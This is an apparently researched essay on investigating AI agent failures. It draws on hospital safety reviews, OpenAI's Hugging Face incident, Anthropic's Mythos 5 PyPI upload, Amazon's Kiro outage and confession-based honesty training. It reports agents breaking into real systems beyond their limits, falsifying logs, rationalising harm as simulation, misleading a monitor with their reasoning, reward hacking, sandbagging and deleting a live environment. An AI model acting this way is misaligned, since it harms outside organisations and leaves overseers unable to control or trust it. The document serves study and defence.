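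That defence is persuasive about inviting outsiders, but less so about the terms of the investigation. A company that follows OpenAI's example will also have a precedent for choosing the dates, keeping its managers' decisions out of scope and editing the result. METR's earlier proposal for such investigations would also have covered whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it arose in training, neither of which METR could examine here.

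OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it earlier in the week the reports came out, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The outside security experts who helped with its investigation worked for its lawyers. Marcus, who wants OpenAI's management replaced, predicted that the employees' warnings would become evidence if anyone sued. A frank account of why an executive put speed first would help other AI companies but add to OpenAI's legal risk.

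### Compared with a good hospital review

OpenAI's investigation had several features of a good review. OpenAI stopped the tests on the day of the final alert without waiting for an investigation. It built a detailed timeline, looked for several contributing factors instead of a single root cause, and adopted some strong remedies. It did not try to blame the on-call staff. It also told the maker of the package store about the flaws that agents had found, and presented its early findings at a security conference three weeks before the reports came out. Hospitals often fail to share lessons this widely.

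ISMP Canada's investigation is also a useful comparison for METR's. The cancer centre invited ISMP Canada, as OpenAI invited METR, and the team spent only three days on site. But it could question the nurses about their decisions and criticise the pharmacy, the doctor's order and the pump's manufacturer. METR and Redwood Research spent twice as long at OpenAI and spoke in depth to nine researchers, but their questions were about the agents. An invited review can be thorough, provided that the host lets the investigators examine its decisions.

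The largest gap is testimony from the people who saw the warnings, who would have presented the case themselves at a morbidity and mortality conference. OpenAI has published the agents' reasoning as they broke into Hugging Face, but not what the team in late May thought it had seen, whom it told, or what the responders on 27 June believed would happen if they let the test run. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals. The people involved could answer these questions without being named, and their answers would be more useful to other companies than another list of the flaws the agents exploited.

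## What logs, explanations and reruns show about cause

An agent's published reasoning is useful to other companies only if it gives the real reason for what the agent did. Anthropic trusted such reasoning in July 2026, when it first disclosed that its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had regularly described the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic reported that they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September Anthropic withdrew part of that account in a much longer assessment.

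### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers usually call something the cause of an agent's failure if the agent would have succeeded without it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, make an exception when a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake and misses it. They treat the missed check as the decisive step, because the system could have recovered until then.

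Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the cause of the fluorouracil overdose would probably be the doctor's order, which left out the pump rate. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, it would be the second nurse's agreement with the wrong figure. The first nurse's arithmetic would not be the cause under either definition.

Searching for one decisive step also has the weakness that critics found in the term "root cause". An easier question is whether the agent would have done the same thing if one condition had been different. Investigators can often answer it by changing that condition and rerunning the agent.

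### The records each cause needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the records investigators need for each of its three categories of cause. The examples in the table come from the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI.

| Category | What it covers | Example from the Mythos 5 incident | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | Anthropic had left out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting failure | Standing instructions, system documentation, change logs, logs from the surrounding software |
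| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The instructions ruled out internet access, but the test machine had it | The user's instructions, material the agent read, details of its tools and their errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | The model treated signs of the real internet as part of a simulation | Reasoning, answers and actions |

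Reasoning and actions can also provide clues to the other two categories. But a transcript does not show whether a developer changed the training, so investigators also need the change logs. "Cognitive" here refers only to visible errors in behaviour and does not imply that a model thinks like a person.

EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, shows what investigators lose without these records. Security researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public does not know whether the model failed to tell the attacker's instructions from the user's, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but to judge whether the fix dealt with the cause, outsiders would need the model's reasoning and documentation of the fix.

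Investigators also have to request records before they are deleted. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. Anthropic still had the transcript of its own test when it discovered the January break-in seven months later, but a customer's transcript might have been deleted by then.

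### Logs

A log is the best evidence of what an agent did, if it is complete. Chen and colleagues collected full records of 220 failures and asked AI models to find the decisive step. Their main method found it 30% of the time. Accuracy fell to 17% when the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the system description, leaving little more than the agents' outputs. They also examined 184 failures from Zhang and colleagues' collection, which records only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them.

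Logs can also be false or incomplete. METR estimated that roughly 7% of the transcripts it reviewed from the Hugging Face attack contained falsified entries. Many more had small gaps, and METR believed it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts are still useful, but investigators should check the most important actions against records the agent could not alter, such as those of the organisation it attacked.

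### Explanations

In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had since tested whether Mythos 5's explanation was credible. They showed each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only 1%, had described 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

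The model could therefore recognise the evidence but kept explaining it away. Some of this may have been reasonable, because it had been told that it had no internet access, and the copies had not seen those instructions. But the instructions do not easily explain why it treated the security companies that installed its package as scripted characters, or why it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

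The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%. When the researchers described the answer as a private note that the test's operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

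An investigator can interview a nurse about an error only afterward, when memory and fear may have changed the nurse's account. A model can be returned to the same point and asked for an explanation a hundred times in different words. This works well for detecting unstable explanations, but it does not establish which answer is true.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that describes it in words. In its reasoning, the model explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of those, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. These descriptions are sometimes fabricated, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. It found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

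The reasoning nevertheless misled another AI. Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in stored transcripts, and it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Human reviewers could be misled in the same way, so it would be sensible for a review committee to read what the agent did and form a view before seeing the agent's explanation.

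Anthropic still trusts the model's reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Familiarity is a weak reason to trust an explanation that excuses the model. Reasoning is more convincing when it counts against the model. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a website after writing that it was real.

### Reruns

To test an explanation, investigators can copy a transcript up to a chosen point, change one thing and let the model continue. They run the continuation many times, with and without the change, and compare the results. Hospitals can't rerun an event this way to test, for example, whether a clearer label would have prevented the fluorouracil overdose.

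The table gives some of Anthropic's results. The experiments began at different points and used different definitions of carrying on, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Carried on without the change | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's limits just before the next action | 100% | 10% |
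| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Research model | Replaced a real company's name with an invented one | 94.5% | 100% |

The first row is the best evidence against the July account. The added evidence raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it made no clear difference to what the model did. If an innocent belief in the simulation had been the whole explanation, doubt should have made the model more cautious. The account was still partly right. When the researchers inserted a flat statement that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never carried out the upload by its original route, although in 22% of reruns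 it looked for a simulated way to do it. The model seems to have continued whenever it was less than certain that its target was real.

Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but for a different reason. It already recognised that the company was real and assumed that the exercise included it, so further proof that it was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice about permission did. Of the 23% that carried on, most only read pages or data. Anthropic did not tell the models in any of the four incidents which systems they could attack. A clear list would have been a simple precaution, but the Mythos 5 results suggest that a model may stop taking such limits into account after a few turns of its own work.

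Anyone who read only the research model's transcript would have thought the model more cautious than it usually was. In the incident, the model recognised a real company's name, declared it out of bounds and stopped. When the researchers reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, though it might have stopped later in the other runs.

Reruns can test remedies as well as causes. This model had started searching the internet after its practice target shut down. The researchers reran the task from that point and gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. In every rerun, it gave up within four turns. A hospital can't rerun a past case, so it has to wait for more patients to find out whether a new checklist works.

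Anthropic reran part of the training, starting from a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and using a broader set of exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the retrained model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic had dropped early versions of a few such exercises, partly because employees found the model much more usable without them, and now considers this a mistake. The experiment supports that judgement but does not measure how much dropping the exercises mattered, because the new set was broader than the dropped one.

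This kind of management decision is missing from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. The most effective remedy therefore did not depend on explaining the model's behaviour.

### Eighty-two per cent of 150 runs

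In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Severe harm included deceiving a person, planting malicious software and breaking into an outsider's system. The runs used new simulated hacking exercises that Anthropic built, rather than reruns of the PyPI incident. The exercises could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, and an automated auditor ran them while trying to draw out bad behaviour.

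Mythos 5's 82% rate comes from 150 runs, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 150)), or a range of roughly 76% to 88%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, with margins of about 7 points. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models, but it could easily explain the 2-point gap between the newer two.

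The margin does not cover differences between the simulation and the real world. Anthropic expects a fixed test would have produced lower rates, because the auditor was actively looking for bad behavior. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had also correctly concluded that the systems or people it dealt with were fake. The 82% is good evidence that Mythos 5 behaved worse than its successors in this exercise, but it is not the probability that the model would attack a real company again.

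### What a rerun cannot reproduce

Reruns of the original transcripts have related problems. Nobody can restore the internet as it was on the day of an attack, and letting the model attack it again would be irresponsible. When Anthropic's reruns lasted more than one turn, another Claude model made up the tool results. A rerun that starts partway through also includes everything the agent had already done, so the agent may continue an attack partly because one is already under way.

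Even a small simulated world can be hard to restore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state and continued each copy with a fixed program that used no AI model. The copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare and in 20 when failures were more common. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

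Investigators should therefore rerun the unchanged case first and compare it with the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed this fault. The differences did not change the final score in any of the 24 states, and nobody has measured whether they would affect a model's behaviour.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should attribute an agent's behaviour to something in its history without a rerun, or a method already checked against reruns. Someone who only reads a transcript can see that a mistake came before a failure but not whether it caused the failure. Their standard is sensible for claims about cause, but outsiders can meet it only if the developer lets them use the model. METR did not have that access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

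### AI analysts

Someone still has to decide which moments are worth rerunning, and the transcripts are usually too long for people to read. Many of METR's transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents METR used to read them produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

METR found these agents unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The analyst did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, made it sound too worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol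 was also one of the models that took part in the attack. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. METR added that people could not have done the work in the time available.

Researchers have measured how well AI analysts find the decisive step in failures where they already have an answer to compare with.

| Source | Failures tested | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Logs containing only agents' outputs | 14.2% |
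| Chen and colleagues | Full records | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full records, with reruns | 33.3% |
| Xu and Gao | Runs of a text game with one deliberately inserted error | 56% to 59% |

Analysts do better when they only need to find the approximate step or the responsible agent. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that reads a log one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, but came within three steps about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases. These methods can help narrow a search but are not reliable enough to establish a cause.

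The higher scores in the last row come from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures. The researchers who built it inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). They therefore know which step caused the failure, but inserted errors can leave clues that natural ones do not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program to score the words of each step without seeing the rest of the run. It found the error in all 311 runs of the text game.

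Xu and Gao also found that models trained on these labels scored almost 100% but lost between 31 and 99 points when ordinary reasoning was added after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. On another collection, a similar word-scoring program found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural failures, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural failures. A company that chose its analyst by its score on inserted errors could easily pick one that finds fewer natural failures.

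Training can still help. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) presents a small model trained for this task, which beat much larger general models by up to 18.18% on the paper's own benchmark. The model's feedback also improved the performance of other agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. This is more persuasive than a benchmark score because it suggests that the diagnoses led to useful repairs.

Several of the models in these tests were well behind the best of late 2026, so current models may do better. But Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the much older GPT-4.1 on the text game, and *Who&When Pro* warns that failures become subtler as agents become more capable.

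People find the task hard too. The experts who labelled Zhang and colleagues' cases were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the decisive steps independently, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI analyst that disagrees with the official answer may therefore be right. Reruns can help settle such disagreements, but they raised accuracy in Chen and colleagues' study by only three points, perhaps because a rerun can test only the steps the analyst already suspects.

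## Who can be blamed when an agent fails

Once a review has established why an agent failed, somebody has to decide how to treat the people and companies involved. One argument is that just culture can't help with this:

1. Just culture protects people who would otherwise hide mistakes because they fear punishment.
2. An agent fears nothing.
3. So just culture has no use when an agent fails.

The second premise is reasonable. An agent has no career or licence to lose, and it normally cannot stop its developer from reading its transcript. But the conclusion does not follow. People have to explain how the agent came to have its task, tools and permissions, and those people have careers to lose. An agent also does not need to feel fear to learn to conceal what it did.

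### What only people know

Some of the exercises Anthropic trains its models on have flaws that let a model score well without doing the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company's teams were writing exercises faster than they could check them. In April the company froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for problems. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed exercises in training longer.

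Nobody can tell from an agent's transcript why a reviewer dismissed a warning. The reviewer might have seen dozens of false alarms that week, or felt pressure from the team that wrote the exercise. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings and trying to make the monitors more precise, which should help in either case. If it had punished the reviewers instead, others might have stopped recording their reasons.

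Companies also have reason to fear a frank account of a failure, because regulators and people who sue can use it against them. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody proves that it was at fault. A company could then no longer escape liability by arguing that its agent acted on its own, and it would gain less from blaming an employee. But it would still benefit if nobody discovered the harm, so staff who reported it would still need protection.

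### The moral crumple zone

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the safety features Volvo had built into the car, which would probably have stopped it in time.

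*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this case to show how people tend to blame the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The same thing happened to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. They shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in one of the tanks, but newspapers blamed human error.

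The driver was looking down, and the operators did shut off the pumps. Elish does not deny these mistakes, but she objects that the public hears about them first and about the designers' and managers' mistakes much later, if at all.

She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered nothing. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident. Her handful of famous cases does not show how common moral crumple zones are. But *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes the same worry in medicine and defence, and gives a practical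 reason: the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

### Amazon's "user error"

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at the company's cloud business, AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the story. In mid-December engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

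Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the outage had affected only one region of the service that helps customers track their costs, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that it was a "coincidence" that an AI tool was involved.

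Amazon is right that permissions matter most, because an agent without permission to delete a system cannot delete it, whatever it decides to do. Amazon also responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which protects against carelessness by both people and agents.

"User error" is still a poor name for what happened, because it leaves out whoever set up the access controls and whoever decided that an agent could inherit an engineer's permissions. A senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". The engineer passes the substitution test if most engineers in that position would have used Kiro in the same way. Amazon's new rule applies to everyone who needs access, so Amazon is treating the problem as a fault in the system, even though its statement doesn't describe it that way.

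The claim of coincidence is weaker. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an agent made this one. A human engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a live system, and Amazon did not explain why Kiro deleted it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which would be a good answer if it had published the error rates with and without them.

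Elish's concept fits the case only in part. The engineers seem to have had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because they could have required Kiro to ask before each action. Amazon did not name the engineer, and its statement mentions no discipline, but it did blame a person and present Kiro, a product it sells, as faultless. Amazon's leaders had also set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking it, so an engineer who gave the agent a job was doing what management wanted.

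A second dispute followed in March, after Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for the review meeting listed "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards among the contributing factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times' report that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" was removed from the document before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions.

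Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that its systems had let the error do more damage than they should have. This is a better explanation than the one for Kiro because it includes a fault that Amazon can fix. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon also denied that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes.

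The deletion may have been innocent if Amazon's account is correct and the first draft overstated the role of AI. But a review that rejects a possible cause should record why, because staff who see it deleted may conclude that the subject is unwelcome. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, which gave people a reason to be careful about what they admitted, even though the cuts were not a punishment for errors.

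Amazon kept its review of the Kiro outage internal, so outsiders cannot tell what the engineer knew. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. The engineer's approval would deserve more scrutiny if Kiro had displayed a plain warning that it was about to delete a live system, because without one the engineer would not have knowingly chosen the deletion.

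### Stopping at the model or the test

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) expected corporations to shift responsibility onto artificial agents. Amazon did the opposite, perhaps because it sells the agent; a company that has only bought an agent has more reason to blame it.

Anthropic also sells its models, and its first explanation of the cybersecurity incidents favoured them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. That explanation was true but incomplete. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so nobody could blame those actions on a misconfigured connection.

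If Anthropic had ended its inquiry in July, it could have sealed the test machines but learned little about the model. It later concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The inquiry should not stop there either, because the model's recklessness does not explain two weaknesses that Anthropic itself disclosed. The company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests were over. METR wants investigators to examine the model's training data as well, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, too many for one badly behaved model to be a likely explanation.

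*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* objects to treating agents as decision-makers, because this moves accountability onto a "non-existent subject". It would place all responsibility on the humans who configure an agent. In the Kiro case, a careless reading of this rule would put the blame back on the engineer with the wrong permissions. The rule is fair only if "configure" also covers the managers who set the targets and the developers who chose the defaults.

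Sometimes nobody deserves blame for a failure. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* summarises a scheme by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who call this a culpability gap. They distinguish it from cases in which nobody can explain what happened and cases in which nobody is in a position to prevent harm. Reviewers can leave a culpability gap open, as ISMP Canada did after the fluorouracil overdose. They should worry much more if nobody can explain the failure or if nobody has the job of preventing the next one.

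### Training as punishment

A nurse hides an error because she expects to suffer for it. Training can teach a model to hide errors even if the model doesn't expect to suffer and feels nothing. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if a misleading account scores better than an honest one, the model will tend to give more misleading accounts.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic therefore tries not to let models' reasoning affect their training scores, although in 2026 it discovered that this had happened by accident in a fraction of its training runs.

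Scoring a model differs from punishing a nurse because the model learns from its scores. A hospital can stop disciplining nurses for honest mistakes and still run a good ward, but a developer has to keep scoring the model's work. The developer can try to score honesty separately.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model. After the model answers a user, OpenAI asks it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission.

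OpenAI then tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that it broke its instructions and did not confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI defines it, this figure seems to be a share of all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

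A more revealing test used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted these sentences. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

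*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses simple arithmetic to explain why a model that cheats might still confess. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick, so the trick earns more reward on average. When the model then has to report whether it cheated, a denial might also fool the judge half the time. Admitting the trick earns more reward on average if the judge accepts the admission more than half the time, which is likely because the model can point to the trick. This argument depends on denial being fairly risky. A more capable model that could predict which lies the judge would believe might do just as well by lying.

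In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, partly because the model kept earning a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic does not describe that reward as part of a confession scheme, but a confession judge could have the same weakness if it rewarded long lists of doubts.

OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept, and the method has other limits. Most missed confessions came from models that were confused or had not noticed their mistake, which was also a major reason why hospital staff failed to report harm. Barak and colleagues add that a model may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. On a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, confessions appeared to get worse with training. In most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to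 avoid a score that would have stopped its release. A reviewer who had only the confession would not know why the model gave wrong answers.

Barak and colleagues compare a confession to an "anonymous tip line", but a model that confesses also keeps the reward for its bad behaviour. The FAA may spare a pilot who reports a violation, but it does not reward her for committing it. Confessions reveal bad behaviour, but the developer still has to remove the rewards that encouraged it. If OpenAI penalised each answer that a model had confessed to, it would discourage confessions. It would be safer to use them to find and fix the flawed training exercises, much as a hospital is supposed to use a nurse's report to fix problems on the ward.

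### Marx's categories and the substitution test

Marx's three categories can describe what agents do, but his responses to them do not fit.

| Category | Closest case | A response that might work |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own practice target unreachable | Repair the test and let the model give up |
| At-risk behaviour | Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, on the assumption that the exercise included it | State which systems it may attack |
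| Reckless behaviour | Mythos 5 continued even when it thought its target might be real | Cut off its access and change its training |

Consoling or disciplining a model achieves nothing. Reminding it of the task's limits is the closest equivalent to coaching, but Anthropic's reruns suggest that the effect can fade within a few turns. The categories also depend on whether the person recognised the risk, which is hard to establish for a model. If Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, as it said, its behaviour would count as at-risk. Anthropic calls the model reckless, meaning that it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm, but Marx's definition of recklessness requires conscious disregard of the risk.

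Marx's principle that the response should not depend on the outcome does carry over. A developer that finds an agent planting malicious software should take it equally seriously whether the target was a practice machine or a real company.

The substitution test breaks down sooner. Another copy of the same model will usually do much the same thing, so using one as the replacement will excuse almost any common failure. A different model makes a better replacement. Mythos 5 would fail that version of the test, because it did severe harm far more often than two newer models in Anthropic's simulated exercises. But Anthropic built those exercises around something Mythos 5 had already done. Anthropic has warned that other scenarios it developed by searching for failures often contain details tailored to the models it was studying. Other models may look better partly because nobody has found the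 version that would make them fail. And if most models on the market would have broken out of the test environment, the comparison would show only that the behaviour was common.

Reviewers can still use the test on the people involved. They could describe the Kiro job to other engineers, leave out the ending, and ask what permissions those engineers would have given the agent.

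## Confidential reports, compulsory reports and independent investigators

Outsiders can question a company's engineers only if the company agrees or the law lets someone require it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call responders identified the agents' message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons.

Three kinds of institution might reveal those reasons. A confidential reporting channel would let a responder describe the decision to somebody outside OpenAI who promised to keep the responder's name secret. A legal duty to report would require OpenAI to tell a public authority about the incident by a deadline. An investigator with legal powers could demand records and question the responders without OpenAI's consent.

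A confidential channel can bring in reports that no legislator would think to require. For example, no law would have mentioned agents leaving each other notes in a store of software packages, but an engineer who found the notes strange might have reported them. The main objection is secrecy. Such a report would not have helped Hugging Face unless somebody passed the warning on, and companies may call information confidential when it is merely embarrassing.

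A legal duty to report failures doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of the most advanced models that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Disclosure brought them bad publicity that any rival that kept quiet avoided. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this disadvantage, but a company could comply by having its lawyers write the shortest account the law allows.

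An investigator with legal powers can ask about whatever a company would rather leave out. OpenAI kept its managers' decisions out of METR's investigation, and a subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over records) could have overridden that choice. But a responder who fears that their answers could lead to prosecution will bring a lawyer and say very little, so the investigator may get plenty of documents and still not understand the decision.

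Combining all three in one body rarely works. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found few systems that aimed both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because a company will not volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine it. They suggest a separate system for each goal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also wants compulsory, voluntary and public reporting to operate alongside one another, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Its review found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had led to missed incidents and data that nobody could compare.

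Several reporting channels can collect more reports than one. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. That is a far higher share than hospitals achieve, but a bird strike is easy to notice and nobody's fault. Reports about an engineer's bad decision would be harder to get.

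### Privilege in American hospitals

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 to encourage hospitals to be more candid about errors. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects analyses from many hospitals and looks for patterns. The analysis is then privileged, so a patient's lawyer normally cannot obtain it or use it in court. The law also forbids hospitals to punish staff for reporting to such an organisation in good faith. A narrow exception to the privilege applies in criminal cases if a judge finds that the material contains evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.

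The privilege does not cover the patient's chart or other original records. If the fluorouracil overdose had happened in an American hospital, the family's lawyer could have obtained the doctor's order, the pharmacy label and the pump's settings, and could have questioned the nurse under oath. But what the nurse told the review team about why 28.8 looked right could have stayed confidential.

Hospitals and patients have disputed this boundary. In 2004 Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. A hospital later argued that the federal privilege let it withhold some of its incident reports. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court rejected that argument for reports that state law required the hospital to keep, so a hospital there cannot make a compulsory record secret by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation.

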